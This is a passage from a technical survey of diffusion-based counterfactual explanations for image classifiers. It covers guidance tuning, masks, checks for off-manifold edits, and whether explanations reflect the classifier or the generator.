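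$$\eta_k=\eta\,\frac{k}{K-1}\cdot\frac{0.85-p}{0.85},$$

where $k$ counts the updates from zero and $p$ is the classifier's current probability for the target label. If $p$ passes 0.85, the strength is zero. With the default $K=15$, the eighth update ($k=7$) at a probability of 0.34 has a strength of $0.5\times0.6=0.3$ times $\eta$. With $K=5$, the first fraction climbs to 1 within five updates instead of fifteen. So the poorer images that Zeng and colleagues found at $K=5$, with an FID of 3.60 against 1.98, may come from rushed guidance as well as from the shorter search.

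### When to stop

Guidance after the label has flipped is wasted or harmful. FiRe stops as soon as the target probability reaches 0.85. Zeng and colleagues found that this lowered the FID from 3.47 to 1.98 and the number of attributes changed from 1.42 to 1.22, without losing any flips. It also reduced sFID from 22.9 to 17.9, the largest fall of any step after the first mask. COUT dropped slightly, from 0.66 to 0.62, as expected when the edit stops before the target probability gets close to 1.

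In a two-class task the label flips at 0.5, so a threshold of 0.85 excludes edits that only just cross the boundary. A higher threshold would give a more obvious smile but also more side effects.

Early stopping suits FiRe because every update produces a finished image. With CLEAR and MaskDiME, the image is still partly noisy when the label first flips, so they have to complete the denoising. They could switch off the guidance at that point, but the remaining unguided steps might undo the edit.

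### What a mask rules out

A mask limits in advance where the explanation can lie. If the mask comes from a heat map, the counterfactual can only show changes in places the heat map marked. Recomputing the map helps when the evidence moves, as with a smile, but each new region still covers a small share of the picture. The X-ray classifier from Section 2 relies on scanner grain, which covers the whole image, so a mask that limits edits to the heart would hide the real cause.

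Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the background perfectly does not establish that the region separates relevant from irrelevant content.

A successful flip is also weak evidence of which parts of an image the classifier normally uses, because edits almost anywhere can change the label. Sobieski and colleagues matched photographs at random with irregular masks covering 10–30% of the picture, and RCSB flipped 87.6% to 99.6% of the labels, depending on the animals and the size of the mask. With the same guidance settings, editing regions chosen by integrated gradients flipped 97.4% of the sorrel and zebra images, against 87.6% for random masks, and 99.9% of the cheetah and cougar images, against 96.6%. The random masks were also somewhat smaller, which may explain part of the gap, so choosing the region well adds at most a few points for some classes.

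Sobieski and colleagues defend masks for a different reason. They argue that without one, a viewer cannot tell which change mattered. In their example, an earlier method turns a jay into a bulbul (another songbird) by altering the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Viewers will tend to pick the change that fits what they already believe. If a mask allows only the head to change and the label flips, the new head was enough to flip it, given the rest of that photograph.

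This reply is good as long as a region that is enough to change the classifier's output is not assumed to be necessary. For one photograph of a cat, editing either the paws or the snout was enough to change the output to "tiger". Someone who tested only the paws might have concluded that the classifier identifies tigers by their paws. A failure to change the output is even less informative, since the search may have been too weak or the generator unable to draw the right feature. A mask is therefore most useful for testing a stated hypothesis, ideally alongside masks of the same size over other regions.

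The developer should allow a global change when the suspected evidence has no particular location, as with lighting, season, a colour cast or scanner grain, or when they have no suspicion yet. RCSB is poorly suited to this because its generator was trained to fill gaps of 20–30% of the picture and begins to perform less well at about 40%. In a latent method, a global edit leaves no original pixels to copy back, so the result should be compared with the photograph after encoding and decoding rather than with the original. Once the global edit has suggested some candidates, the developer can use masks to test them one by one.

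### A tuning procedure

The sensitivity figures for CLEAR and FiRe come from tests on one task, smiles on CelebA-HQ, that varied one setting at a time. These figures suggest an order for tuning the settings, but they still need to be checked for each new task on images set aside for tuning. Reasonable starting values are 40% noise, 20 steps for a method like CLEAR, and a region of about 5% for a mouth, 12% for signs of age or 30% for a whole animal.

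1. **Check the unedited picture.** In a latent method, encode and decode some photographs and classify the results. If labels change without any edit, copy the original background into every image the classifier receives. If they still change, the decoder is losing something inside the region and needs replacing or retraining.
2. **Set the region.** If many labels fail to flip but the pictures look good, enlarge the region first, since a slightly oversized one does little harm. If the edge shows, widen or blur it.
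3. **Set the starting noise.** A low flip rate together with poor pictures points to too little noise. If labels flip but the hair, pose or identity changes inside the region, reduce the noise. In CLEAR this also reduces the total guidance, so raise the guidance scale in proportion to see the effect of noise alone.
4. **Set the strength.** Raise it if the target probability is still climbing when the run ends. Lower it if the requested feature looks exaggerated or unrelated attributes change.
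5. **Add steps last**, and only if labels still fail to flip.
6. **Stop early where the method allows it.** If the label flips well before the end and the picture keeps changing, stop at a fixed target probability such as 0.85, and lower that threshold if the edits still look overdone.

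## Checking for off-manifold edits

The tuning advice in Section 6 relies mostly on flip rate and FID, but an edit can score well on both and still leave the data manifold.

### What flip rate, FID and sFID miss

Flip rate counts every image whose edit changes the target classifier's label, even if the edit is only adversarial noise. On CelebA faces with the added copyright tag (Section 5), Bender and colleagues found that DiME flipped 88.5% of the labels, but only 12.4% of those flips, or about 11% of all the images, also worked on an imitation of the classifier.

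FID can give the worse method the better score. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) compared a plain gradient search over pixels with a method built on an invertible generative network. On handwritten digits, the pixel search had the better FID (24.9 against 37.9), although its target digits were harder to recognise. They computed FID with their own small network, and think its features may have missed the pixel search's tiny changes. On CelebA-HQ faces, FID ranked the two methods correctly.

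Copying pixels from the original image also makes FID misleadingly low (Section 1), as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. On the CelebA-HQ smile task, CLEAR has an FID of 2.18 and an sFID of 17.4.

sFID only takes the edited face's own original out of the comparison set. The copied background is still a real photograph, and it still dominates the features. Nor would perfect images score zero, because two sets of different photographs differ by chance, and small sets differ more. The main results in *CLEAR* and *MaskDiME* include no sFID for untouched photographs, so a reader can't tell how much of the 17.4 comes from editing.

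### A benchmark with separate guiding and judging classifiers

Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers from 2022 to 2025 on steering pretrained generators, and 15 reported neither precision nor recall, the only measures in the survey that Lee and Lee say can reveal a departure from the manifold. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in a network's feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. At least four of the papers also ran a high risk of circular evaluation. FreeDoM, for example, uses the same networks to guide and score its images. None of the 17 papers is about counterfactuals, and a few restore damaged photographs, where flip rate doesn't apply. But the comparisons in *CLEAR* and *MaskDiME* also omit precision and recall.

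Lee and Lee's own benchmark matches 30 ImageNet bird classes, such as "goldfinch", to 143 species in a separate collection of photographs. The generator takes the broad class as input, and the gradient of a species classifier steers each image towards one species. Lee and Lee then evaluate the result with a second species classifier. For each setting, they generate 64 images per species, or 9,152 in total.

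They measure realism with *guided-class FID*, which they call Child FID. It compares the generated images with the bird photographs and should rise only when the images get worse. Ordinary FID, measured against all of ImageNet, also rises when guidance works, because a set of chosen bird species looks less like ImageNet as a whole.

The table compares the latent model DiT-XL/2 with the pixel model JiT-H.

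| | DiT-XL/2 | JiT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Judged as the right species, no species guidance | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Guided-class FID, no species guidance | 42.8 | 41.0 |
| Judged as the right species, guided | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary FID, guided | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Guided-class FID, guided | 38.1 | 32.9 |

The guided models tie on accuracy and ordinary FID. JiT-H is about 5 points ahead on guided-class FID, but it was already 1.8 points ahead before the species classifier had any influence.

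Scoring the edits with a separate classifier keeps a model from doing well merely by fooling the classifier that guides it, unless the two classifiers share weaknesses. Matching the accuracy also rules out the explanation that one model was pushed harder toward the target class. The comparison can't show why JiT-H does better, since the two models differ in space, prediction target, size and training (Section 4).

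The evidence that DiT's images are further off the manifold is also weaker than it looks. Lee and Lee define guided-class FID as a comparison within one species, but 64 images are too few for that, so they pool all 9,152 and compare them with about 90,000 photographs of 525 species. A realistic picture of the wrong species therefore worsens a model's FID very little, and pictures of the wrong species are common. A generator that ignored the guidance and picked evenly among the listed species in each class would be right 21% of the time (30/143), not far below 26.6%.

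FID worsens when images are repetitive as well as when they are unrealistic. DiT had higher precision, which measures realism alone, than JiT-H. But DiT's recall was lower, at about 0.49 against up to 0.59, and under strong guidance many of its birds shared the same pose and a dark background. Repetition therefore probably explains some of the gap in guided-class FID. Repetition matters less for counterfactuals because every edit starts from a different photograph.

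The benchmark shows that two models with equal accuracy and equal FID can produce quite different sets of images. Several of its methods can also be used on counterfactuals. The first checks below work on a single image, and the later ones need hundreds.

### Look at the difference image

One way to check for an off-manifold edit is to subtract the original image from the edited one and amplify the difference until the faintest changes are visible, using the same amplification for every picture. If the edit passes, the difference has a shape that fits the label, such as the outline of the lips and cheeks for a smile. If it fails, the difference looks like static or a repeating texture, and none of its edges follow any part of the face.

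Masks make this check easier to pass. Zeng and colleagues publish difference images for CLEAR that are blank outside the editable region because the method copies the original pixels there. A neat patch around the mouth therefore shows only where the mask was, and the check has to look at the texture inside the patch. For a latent method that does not copy pixels back, it is better to subtract the encoded and decoded original than the original itself (Section 6).

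The size of the difference between the original and edited images is a poor guide to whether an edit is off-manifold. In one example from Hvilshøj and colleagues, where the aim was to turn a 7 into a 9, an edit that still looked like a 7 was about ten times closer to the original than one that looked like a 9.

A tiny edit can also be correct. Hvilshøj and colleagues used a dataset of digits in which the label depends only on the position of a dot in the top-left corner. A correct counterfactual therefore moves the dot and leaves the digit alone. The method based on an invertible network did this, while the pixel search altered the digit. Someone who expected the digit to matter could easily have preferred the pixel search's edit.

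### Ask a second classifier

The judging classifier can be a copy of the target classifier, trained from different starting weights, or an independent classifier trained on the true labels. Bender and colleagues use a copy for their non-adversarial rate (Section 5). Hvilshøj and colleagues use an independent classifier, and call the share of edits on which it agrees with the target classifier the *oracle score*. The choice matters when the target classifier has learned something wrong. If it relies on the copyright tag, a good copy will too, and will accept an edit that only adds the tag, while an independent classifier trained on untagged faces will reject it. An edit that the copy accepts and the independent classifier rejects may therefore reveal a real flaw in the target classifier, so both are worth running.

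The edits pass if the judge's label changes about as often as its labels match the target classifier's on real photographs, and fail if the judge's label mostly stays the same.

An edit that passes may still be adversarial, because some adversarial edits work on many networks. Hvilshøj and colleagues tested three methods on the make-up attribute in CelebA-HQ. The last two columns cover only the edits that changed the target classifier's prediction.

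| Method | Flip rate | Independent classifier agrees | FID (their own network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search over pixels | 96.1% | 82.8% | 206 |
| Search guided by class prototypes | 81.1% | 32.8% | 484 |
| Invertible generative network | 99.3% | 89.9% | 98 |

The prototype method clearly does poorly on the independent classifier check. But the pixel search scores only 7 points below the generative network, even though the pixel search's images were much less realistic.

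The score also depends on the judge. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same edited digits twice, the second time with a judge retrained on differently scaled pixel values. Agreement fell from 73% to 48% on the pixel search's edits, but only from 93% to 92% on the generative network's. It is therefore better to use several judges, and a large disagreement among them is a warning that the edits may be off-manifold.

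When a dataset has many labels, using a separate classifier for each one gives more information about an edit. Hvilshøj and colleagues propose the *Label Variation Score*, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between probability distributions) between a classifier's outputs before and after the edit. For an edit that adds make-up, the score should be high for "make-up", may be fairly high for "lipstick", and should be low for "smiling". The prototype method scored low on every label, including the intended one, as expected if its edits are noise that affects only the target classifier.

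### Compare with real images of the target class

An FID that pools both directions of an edit can miss a total failure. Suppose one feature measures how much a face smiles. It averages 0 for unsmiling faces and 4 for smiling ones, with the same standard deviation in both groups. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

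If half the faces in a dataset smile and a method flips every label, FID over the whole dataset can't distinguish invisible edits from perfect ones. It is zero in both cases, because the overall distribution is the same whether the two groups stay where they were or swap places. Comparing only the unsmiling faces edited to "smiling" with real smiling faces does reveal the difference. For example, if the unsmiling and smiling groups have means of 0 and 4 on a single feature and equal variance, FID is $(4-0)^2=16$ for invisible edits and 0 for perfect edits.

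FID is best computed separately for each target label, using only the edits that changed the classifier's prediction to that label. When the edits add a smile, for example, the comparison set contains only real smiling faces, so it excludes the unsmiling originals. The result is easier to interpret alongside two reference values, the FID between the unedited unsmiling faces and the real smiling faces, and the FID between two separate sets of real smiling faces. All the sets should be the same size.

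The edits pass if their score moves well away from that of the untouched faces and towards that of real smiling faces. If the score stays near that of the untouched faces, the edits flipped the labels but made little visible change. If it is worse than the untouched faces' score, the edits damaged the pictures.

Aiming for the lowest possible FID is not sensible, because unnecessary edits can lower it. If smiling faces in the data are more often women's, a method that adds smiles could lower its FID by making men look like women, whereas a minimal edit would change only the mouth. Backgrounds copied from the original images also shrink every difference in FID, so it helps to repeat the measurement on crops around the editable region.

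### Sweep the guidance strength

Papers usually report a method's results at a single edit strength that its developers chose. Editing the same images at five or more strengths and plotting realism against flip rate shows how close that setting is to the point where realism drops sharply. A method passes if realism stays about level as the flip rate rises. It fails if the curve has a bend beyond which realism rapidly worsens while the flip rate barely increases.

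*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its method, C-VCE, builds a layer of named attributes such as "smiling" into the generator and edits an image by switching an attribute on or off. The paper compares C-VCE with L-DVCE, a latent version of DVCE, on CelebA smiles. At the chosen settings the two had similar sFIDs, 11.42 for C-VCE and 11.65 for L-DVCE. This sFID compares local windows of the images, so the figures are not on the same scale as CLEAR's. L-DVCE flipped more labels, 99.8% against 97.9%.

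L-DVCE and C-VCE behaved differently when their strengths were varied. As L-DVCE's flip rate approached 100%, its sFID rose above 24, more than double its value at the chosen setting. The extra strength could barely improve the flip rate, because L-DVCE already failed on only about one image in 600 at that setting. Teeth glowed in L-DVCE's images, and at high strengths white patches appeared on the faces. C-VCE's images changed smoothly over its own range of strengths.

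An earlier, cruder test had hinted that some edits were off-manifold. At the chosen settings, an ordinary face detector failed on 3.8% of L-DVCE's images and 2.4% of C-VCE's. Both methods work in latent space, so these results don't show how latent space compares with pixel space.

Realism should be reported alongside the flip rate, because a method can score well on realism by barely editing the image. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, a rare combination in CelebA, L-DVCE flipped 74.8% of the labels and C-VCE only 1.3%. C-VCE's images looked better mainly because it had suppressed the edit.

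By Lee and Lee's rule, guidance is working if ordinary FID rises while guided-class FID falls, and doing damage if both rise. PixelFlow fails this test. Between strengths 2 and 5, its ordinary FID rose from 11.7 to 28.2 and its guided-class FID from 36.2 to 47.7, while accuracy fell. DiT is harder to judge. Between strengths 0.1 and 0.5, its ordinary FID rose from 6.7 to 14.2, but its guided-class FID improved slightly, from 38.1 to 36.7. That counts as a success under the rule, but Lee and Lee call it adversarial-like because the improvement was so small and the birds had started to look alike. Someone therefore still has to inspect the images as well as the FID scores.

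### Autoencoder scores and their faults

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, proposed two scores that work on individual images. Both rely on the fact that an autoencoder reproduces best the kind of image it was trained on. Let $c$ be the counterfactual, $AE_q$ an autoencoder trained only on the target class, $AE_p$ one trained only on the original class, and $AE$ one trained on everything. Then

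$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\lVert c-AE_q(c)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert c-AE_p(c)\rVert_2^2+\epsilon},\qquad \mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\lVert AE_q(c)-AE(c)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert c\rVert_1+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. An IM1 well below 1 is a pass, since the target-class autoencoder then reproduces the image better than the original-class one does. A value near or above 1 is a failure. IM2 should be low, but it has no natural threshold. In an example from Van Looveren and Klaise, a few changed pixels made a classifier label a 5 as a 3, but the autoencoders' reconstructions showed that the image was still closer to a 5.

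On digits, IM1 works tolerably when averaged over many images. Hvilshøj and colleagues found average scores of 0.88 for the invertible generative network and 0.99 for the pixel search. Scores for single images are less reliable because some classes are easier to reproduce than others. When the researchers turned a 1 into a 7 and into a 0, the results looked equally realistic, but the 7's score was twice as good.

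IM2 has worse faults. It gave an almost black image a better score than a readable 8, probably because an empty image is easy to reproduce. The score also depends on how the pixel values are scaled, and published IM2 figures use different scales. Comparing the prototype method on one scale with the generative network on another would reverse their order. Hvilshøj and colleagues also cite *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that IM2 fails to identify images from outside the data.

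Neither IM1 nor IM2 works on faces. On the CelebA-HQ make-up task, IM1 was 0.98 for the pixel search, 0.99 for the prototype method and 1.03 for the generative network, which had the worst score even though its images were the most realistic. The order was also wrong under IM2. These scores are best used only on simple images, with the same autoencoders and pixel scale for every method, and with the numerator and denominator of each fraction reported separately.

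### Reading an ImageNet comparison

*CLEAR* (Zeng et al.) compares pixel and latent methods on turning sorrels into zebras and back. These are its results for five of the methods. Similarity compares the features of the original and edited images. For similarity and COUT (Section 6), higher is better.

| Method | Space | FID | sFID | Similarity | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCSB | pixel | 8.0 | 16.2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 94.7% |
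| MaskDiME | pixel | 32.5 | 39.7 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 99.7% |
| LDCE, class version | latent | 84.2 | 107.2 | 0.78 | −0.06 | 88.0% |
| LDCE, text version | latent | 82.4 | 107.2 | 0.71 | −0.21 | 81.0% |
| ECED-v | latent | 33.0 | 45.2 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 98.0% |
| ECED-r | latent | 63.1 | 97.8 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 98.5% |
| CLEAR | latent | 24.3 | 31.3 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 99.9% |

RCSB scores highest on realism but not on flip rate (Section 6). Its similarity of 0.88 suggests that it also changes the animal more than CLEAR does.

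MaskDiME flips nearly every label and has the highest COUT, but its FID is four times RCSB's, even though both work on pixels.

LDCE's images are the least realistic of the five. It has no mask, so its scores don't benefit from pixels copied from the original image. Most labels flip, but its COUT shows that pasting in the most heavily changed pixels does not move the classifier to the target. The flips must therefore depend on changes spread across the picture, which could be adversarial noise or a redrawn scene. A difference image would help to tell which.

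The two versions of ECED, a latent method, differ by 30 FID points, which is more than the gap between many pixel and latent methods. CLEAR has the best FID of the latent methods and beats MaskDiME, but not RCSB.

Whether a method works in pixels or in latent codes seems to predict very little about image quality here. Comparing only RCSB with LDCE suggests that latent methods make much worse images, but comparing only MaskDiME with CLEAR suggests the opposite. The full comparison also includes DiME, a pixel method with an FID of 222.9 that flipped no labels. Masks explain only some of the pattern, since ACE also copies original pixels back and its best FID is 67.7.

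The gap is smaller for the other two pairs of animals. For Persian and Egyptian cats, RCSB's sFID is 40.0 and CLEAR's is 42.1, compared with 16.2 and 31.3 for horses and zebras. CLEAR and ECED-v have better FIDs than MaskDiME for this pair of cats and for cougars and cheetahs.

Most of these numbers come from separate experiments. Guo and colleagues took the rows for ACE, LDCE and RCSB from those methods' own papers, and the rows for DiME, FastDiME and DVCE from the RCSB paper. The same figures reappear in *CLEAR*. The generators and editable regions also differ (Section 6). The comparison gives no margins of error, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

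It also doesn't settle whether the edits are off-manifold, because it includes no second classifier, no FID for each target class and no sweep of guidance strength. CLEAR's 99.9% could in principle include adversarial edits inside the mask. To isolate the effect of the space, a study would need to run a pixel generator and a latent generator of similar quality on the same photographs, with the same classifier and editable region. It would then need to compare them at equal flip rates, using judges that neither method had used for guidance.

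## Checking that the explanation describes the classifier and not the generator

An edit can pass every realism check in Section 7 and still misdescribe the classifier, because a realistic picture may show what the generator associates with the new label rather than what the classifier responds to. An adversarial edit does show something the classifier responds to, but people can't make sense of it.

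Most ways of making an edit readable give the generator more influence over it, and a generator can remove adversarial edits. Removing them hides part of how the classifier works if they exploit patterns that help to classify real images, but the explanation loses little if they exploit accidents of training.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial edits exploit real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed small change $\delta$:

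$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Suppose a feature averages 0.5 for smiling faces and −0.5 for unsmiling ones, and an invisible change to the image can move it by 0.8 in either direction. Its usefulness is 0.5 but falls to −0.3 in the worst case, so the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training still favors classifiers that use it, because it optimizes only for accuracy.

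To show that images contain predictive features people can't see, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 photograph a random target label, added a small adversarial change that made a standard classifier assign that label, and relabelled the photograph to match. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, yet a new classifier trained only on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs. The invisible changes must have carried information that also holds in real images.

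They conclude that forcing explanations to look natural hides features that matter to the classifier. In their view, explanations can be both readable and faithful only if developers also change how they train the classifier. That advice doesn't help someone explaining an existing classifier.

Not every adversarial edit works this way, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for edits that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some non-robust features look meaningless on their own but occur with visible ones, while others are separate artefacts of the dataset. All the predictive patterns matter to a developer because they affect decisions about real images, while bugs matter mainly to someone worried about attacks.

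Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial edits often transfer between two classifiers trained on the same task because the classifiers tend to learn similar non-robust features. The second-classifier check in Section 7 is therefore good at catching edits that exploit a flaw in one classifier, but an invisible edit that exploits a predictive pattern may well pass it.

### Why off-manifold behaviour can mislead about real inputs

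The case for ignoring off-manifold behaviour comes from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020). The paper proved that for any classifier with bounded slopes and any chosen picture, there is another classifier that gives exactly the same output everywhere on the data manifold but has a gradient heat map that looks almost like that picture.

Agreement on the manifold fixes the classifier's slopes only in the $d$ directions along it, so the slopes in the other $D-d$ directions can take any value. After rescaling, the mean squared error between the new heat map and the chosen picture is at most $d/D$. With the highest estimate of $d$ for ImageNet in Section 4, this bound is 43/196,608, or about 0.0002.

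Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants by

$$0.9\times\text{gender}+0.1\times\text{income},$$

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The weights make the discrimination obvious. The bank then adds a third variable, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is zero, so adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and gender looks irrelevant.

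Anders and colleagues studied heat maps, but the same trick works on a counterfactual search. An unrestricted search needs a change of length only 0.0009 to raise the new score by 1, and nearly all of that change is in income and taxes. The resulting record breaks the tax rule, so it can't match a real person. If the search has to keep taxes at 0.4 times income, the slope is 0.9 for gender and about 0.09 for income and taxes together, which makes the discrimination visible again. Anders and colleagues propose an equivalent repair for heat maps, projecting them onto the manifold's local directions.

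This matters even when the bank is honest, because ordinary training also leaves the classifier's off-manifold slopes more or less arbitrary (Section 2). Two classifiers could have matching outputs on every real image and still get different off-manifold counterfactuals.

The two arguments are compatible. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe vary among real images, so they lie along the manifold even though people can't see them. The slopes that Anders and colleagues describe lie in directions in which real images do not vary. For explaining decisions about real images, the ideal generator would therefore keep changes to the patterns and remove changes along the slopes. Actual generators probably remove some of both, since their training includes no information about which faint patterns a given classifier uses.

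### Counterfactuals that match what the classifier has learned

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) try to define faithfulness without an outside generator. They begin with a handwritten 9 that three methods turned into a 7. The three results looked very different, but the classifier was highly confident in all of them, so a flipped label can't show which is most faithful.

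Their definition is that a faithful counterfactual should be a likely sample from $p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$, the distribution of images that the classifier itself, with weights $\theta$, associates with the target label $y^+$. A classifier doesn't normally generate images, but its outputs can define such a distribution. Let the energy $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x\mid y^+)$ be minus the classifier's raw score for the target label, before conversion to a probability. Low energy then means a likely image. To draw samples, Altmeyer and colleagues start from a random image and repeat

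$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x\mathcal{E}_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon_j\,r_j,$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is a step size and $r_j$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient moves the image towards a higher score, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending in the same place.

A counterfactual's *unfaithfulness* is its average distance from these samples. Its *implausibility* is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

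The method, ECCCo, adds two terms to the usual classification loss and distance. One is the energy of the counterfactual, so the search itself needs no samples. The other penalises uncertainty, using conformal prediction. This technique uses held-out data to find the set of labels that could reasonably apply to any given input. Unusual inputs tend to get larger sets, which ECCCo penalises. A variant, ECCCo+, searches over a limited number of principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) instead of pixels.

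The table gives the results on handwritten digits for a simple network and for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. REVISE is the latent search from Section 2.

| Method | Simple network: unfaithfulness | Simple network: implausibility | LeNet-5: unfaithfulness | LeNet-5: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel search | 0.247 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.335 |
| REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.248 | 0.301 |
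| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 | 0.248 | 0.387 |
| ECCCo+ | 0.246 | 0.306 | 0.248 | 0.310 |

On the simple network, ECCCo's counterfactuals are 2% less unfaithful than REVISE's and 40% less plausible. On LeNet-5, the two methods tie on unfaithfulness. These results are weak evidence that latent search produces counterfactuals unfaithful to image classifiers, or that ECCCo's are more faithful.

The gap is larger on a table of California housing data. For a group of ordinary networks, ECCCo scored 3.69 on unfaithfulness and 1.94 on implausibility, while REVISE scored 3.96 and 0.58. For networks also trained to generate data, the two methods were nearly equal on unfaithfulness (1.40 and 1.39) and close on implausibility (0.69 and 0.59). Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that faithful counterfactuals are also plausible when the classifier has learned a realistic picture of the data. When it hasn't, a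 plausible counterfactual may make it look as though it has.

ECCCo+ was slightly less faithful than ECCCo on the simple network. "Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals" suggests that the principal components miss some of the variation in the data, and that vulnerable classifiers may be especially sensitive to the missing variation.

The measure favours ECCCo, which minimises the same energy that produces the samples. A deeper problem is that adding the same function $c(x)$ to the raw score of every label leaves an ordinary classifier's probabilities unchanged but changes its energy, and so the samples. Two classifiers with identical predictions on every image could therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals. The definition makes most sense for networks that are also trained to fit the energy to the data, and few deployed image classifiers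 are trained this way.

### Decoding the classifier's own features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, make the edit in the classifier's last layer of features, just before it chooses a label. There the boundary between two labels is flat. If $z$ is the image's feature vector, $s$ its signed distance from the boundary and $n$ the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, their method, Mirror-CFE, moves the features to

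$$z_k=z-2k\,s\,n.$$

At $k=0.5$ the features reach the boundary, and at $k=1$ they reach the mirror image of the starting point, where the confidences in the two labels have swapped. A trained decoder turns each $z_k$ into a picture, so the viewer sees a gradual transition instead of a single edit.

Chowdhury and colleagues use the classifier, with its weights frozen, as the encoder. On three datasets of digits, clothes and blood cells, the classifier's confidence in the decoded picture differed from the intended value by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points on average. But the decoder is trained directly to make these values agree, so the result is weak evidence that the visible change is the right one. Chowdhury and colleagues report this difference only for their own method, because the other methods have no intended confidence to compare with.

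Chowdhury and colleagues also blur each counterfactual and classify it again, expecting the blur to destroy adversarial changes. On images of clothes and blood cells, 99% of Mirror-CFE's first label flips survived the blur. But they describe the first flips in their blood-cell example and in two of their three clothing examples as adversarial. A plain adversarial attack on the blood-cell images also survived in 99% of cases. The blur test therefore evidently misses many adversarial edits, at least for these classifiers.

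Mirror-CFE's images also depend on a generator, because a decoder trained to make realistic images determines how a change in features looks. On larger images, the last-layer features held too little fine detail for the decoder to produce a sharp picture, so Chowdhury and colleagues passed it detail from earlier layers.

The method did suggest one cause of error that is easy to test. When the classifier mistook a coat for a shirt, the edit towards "coat" removed the coat's checked pattern. Many shirts in that dataset are checked, so the pattern may have led to the error. Running the classifier on photographs of plain and checked coats would show whether it did.

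C-VCE, by Oueslati and colleagues, makes the classifier part of the generator. The explanation then describes the combined model, so the method can't be used to audit a classifier someone else has already trained.

### How a generator distorts the account

Generators learn which attributes occur together in their training images, and may change them together. C-VCE almost always failed to add beards to women, a rare combination in CelebA (Section 7). This failure reflects which faces are in the dataset, so it isn't evidence about a classifier.

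The reverse error is to attribute the classifier's behaviour to the generator. Bender and colleagues found that their method, SCE, could flip the label "blond" either by changing the hair colour or by altering features that distinguish men from women. If most blond people in the photographs were women, a diffusion model might change both together even if the classifier used only hair colour. SCE gives some protection against confusing the two cases, because after finding one counterfactual it blocks the directions already used and searches for another. If the second counterfactual flips the label without changing the hair, the classifier probably does respond to the other features.

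Features the generator can't draw are harder to notice (Section 2). Farid and colleagues ran into this when they asked InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images from written instructions, for pictures of objects that their classifier got wrong. InstructPix2Pix often could not follow the instructions, which they took as a sign that other models have the same gaps as their classifier.

The effect of bias in the generator's training data is less well measured. Farid and colleagues warn that social biases in public diffusion models may carry over into counterfactuals, but they did not measure this. For example, if a generator draws most doctors as men, an edit towards "doctor" could make a woman look like a man even if the classifier ignores gender.

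Medical images are a further difficulty. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduced FastDiME and trained its generators on the medical collections themselves. Its FID was still 61 and 64 on two sets of chest X-rays and 86 on skin lesions, compared with 4.2 on CelebA smiles. The comparison isn't fair, because the image sizes differ and FID relies on a network trained on everyday photographs, but the figures are a reason for caution with medical images.

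### Classifiers with a planted shortcut

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label describes, such as a pacemaker in images labeled for heart disease. If researchers add the shortcut themselves, they know what a faithful explanation should show.

Bender and colleagues did this three times. One classifier learned to recognise smiles in images of faces where a copyright tag tended to appear with a smile (Section 5). Another learned to classify the brightness of a square, but the background's brightness was correlated with the square's, and the classifier came to rely on the background. The third learned to recognise malignant lymph-node tissue from data that simulated all the malignant samples coming from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. This is similar to the scanner-grain example in Section 2.

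A program with access to the correct answers then stood in for the user. It received the counterfactuals and proposed corrections to the training data, and the researchers retrained the classifier. They measured the *gain*, the share of the classifier's errors on shortcut-free data that retraining removed. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, the gain is 50%.

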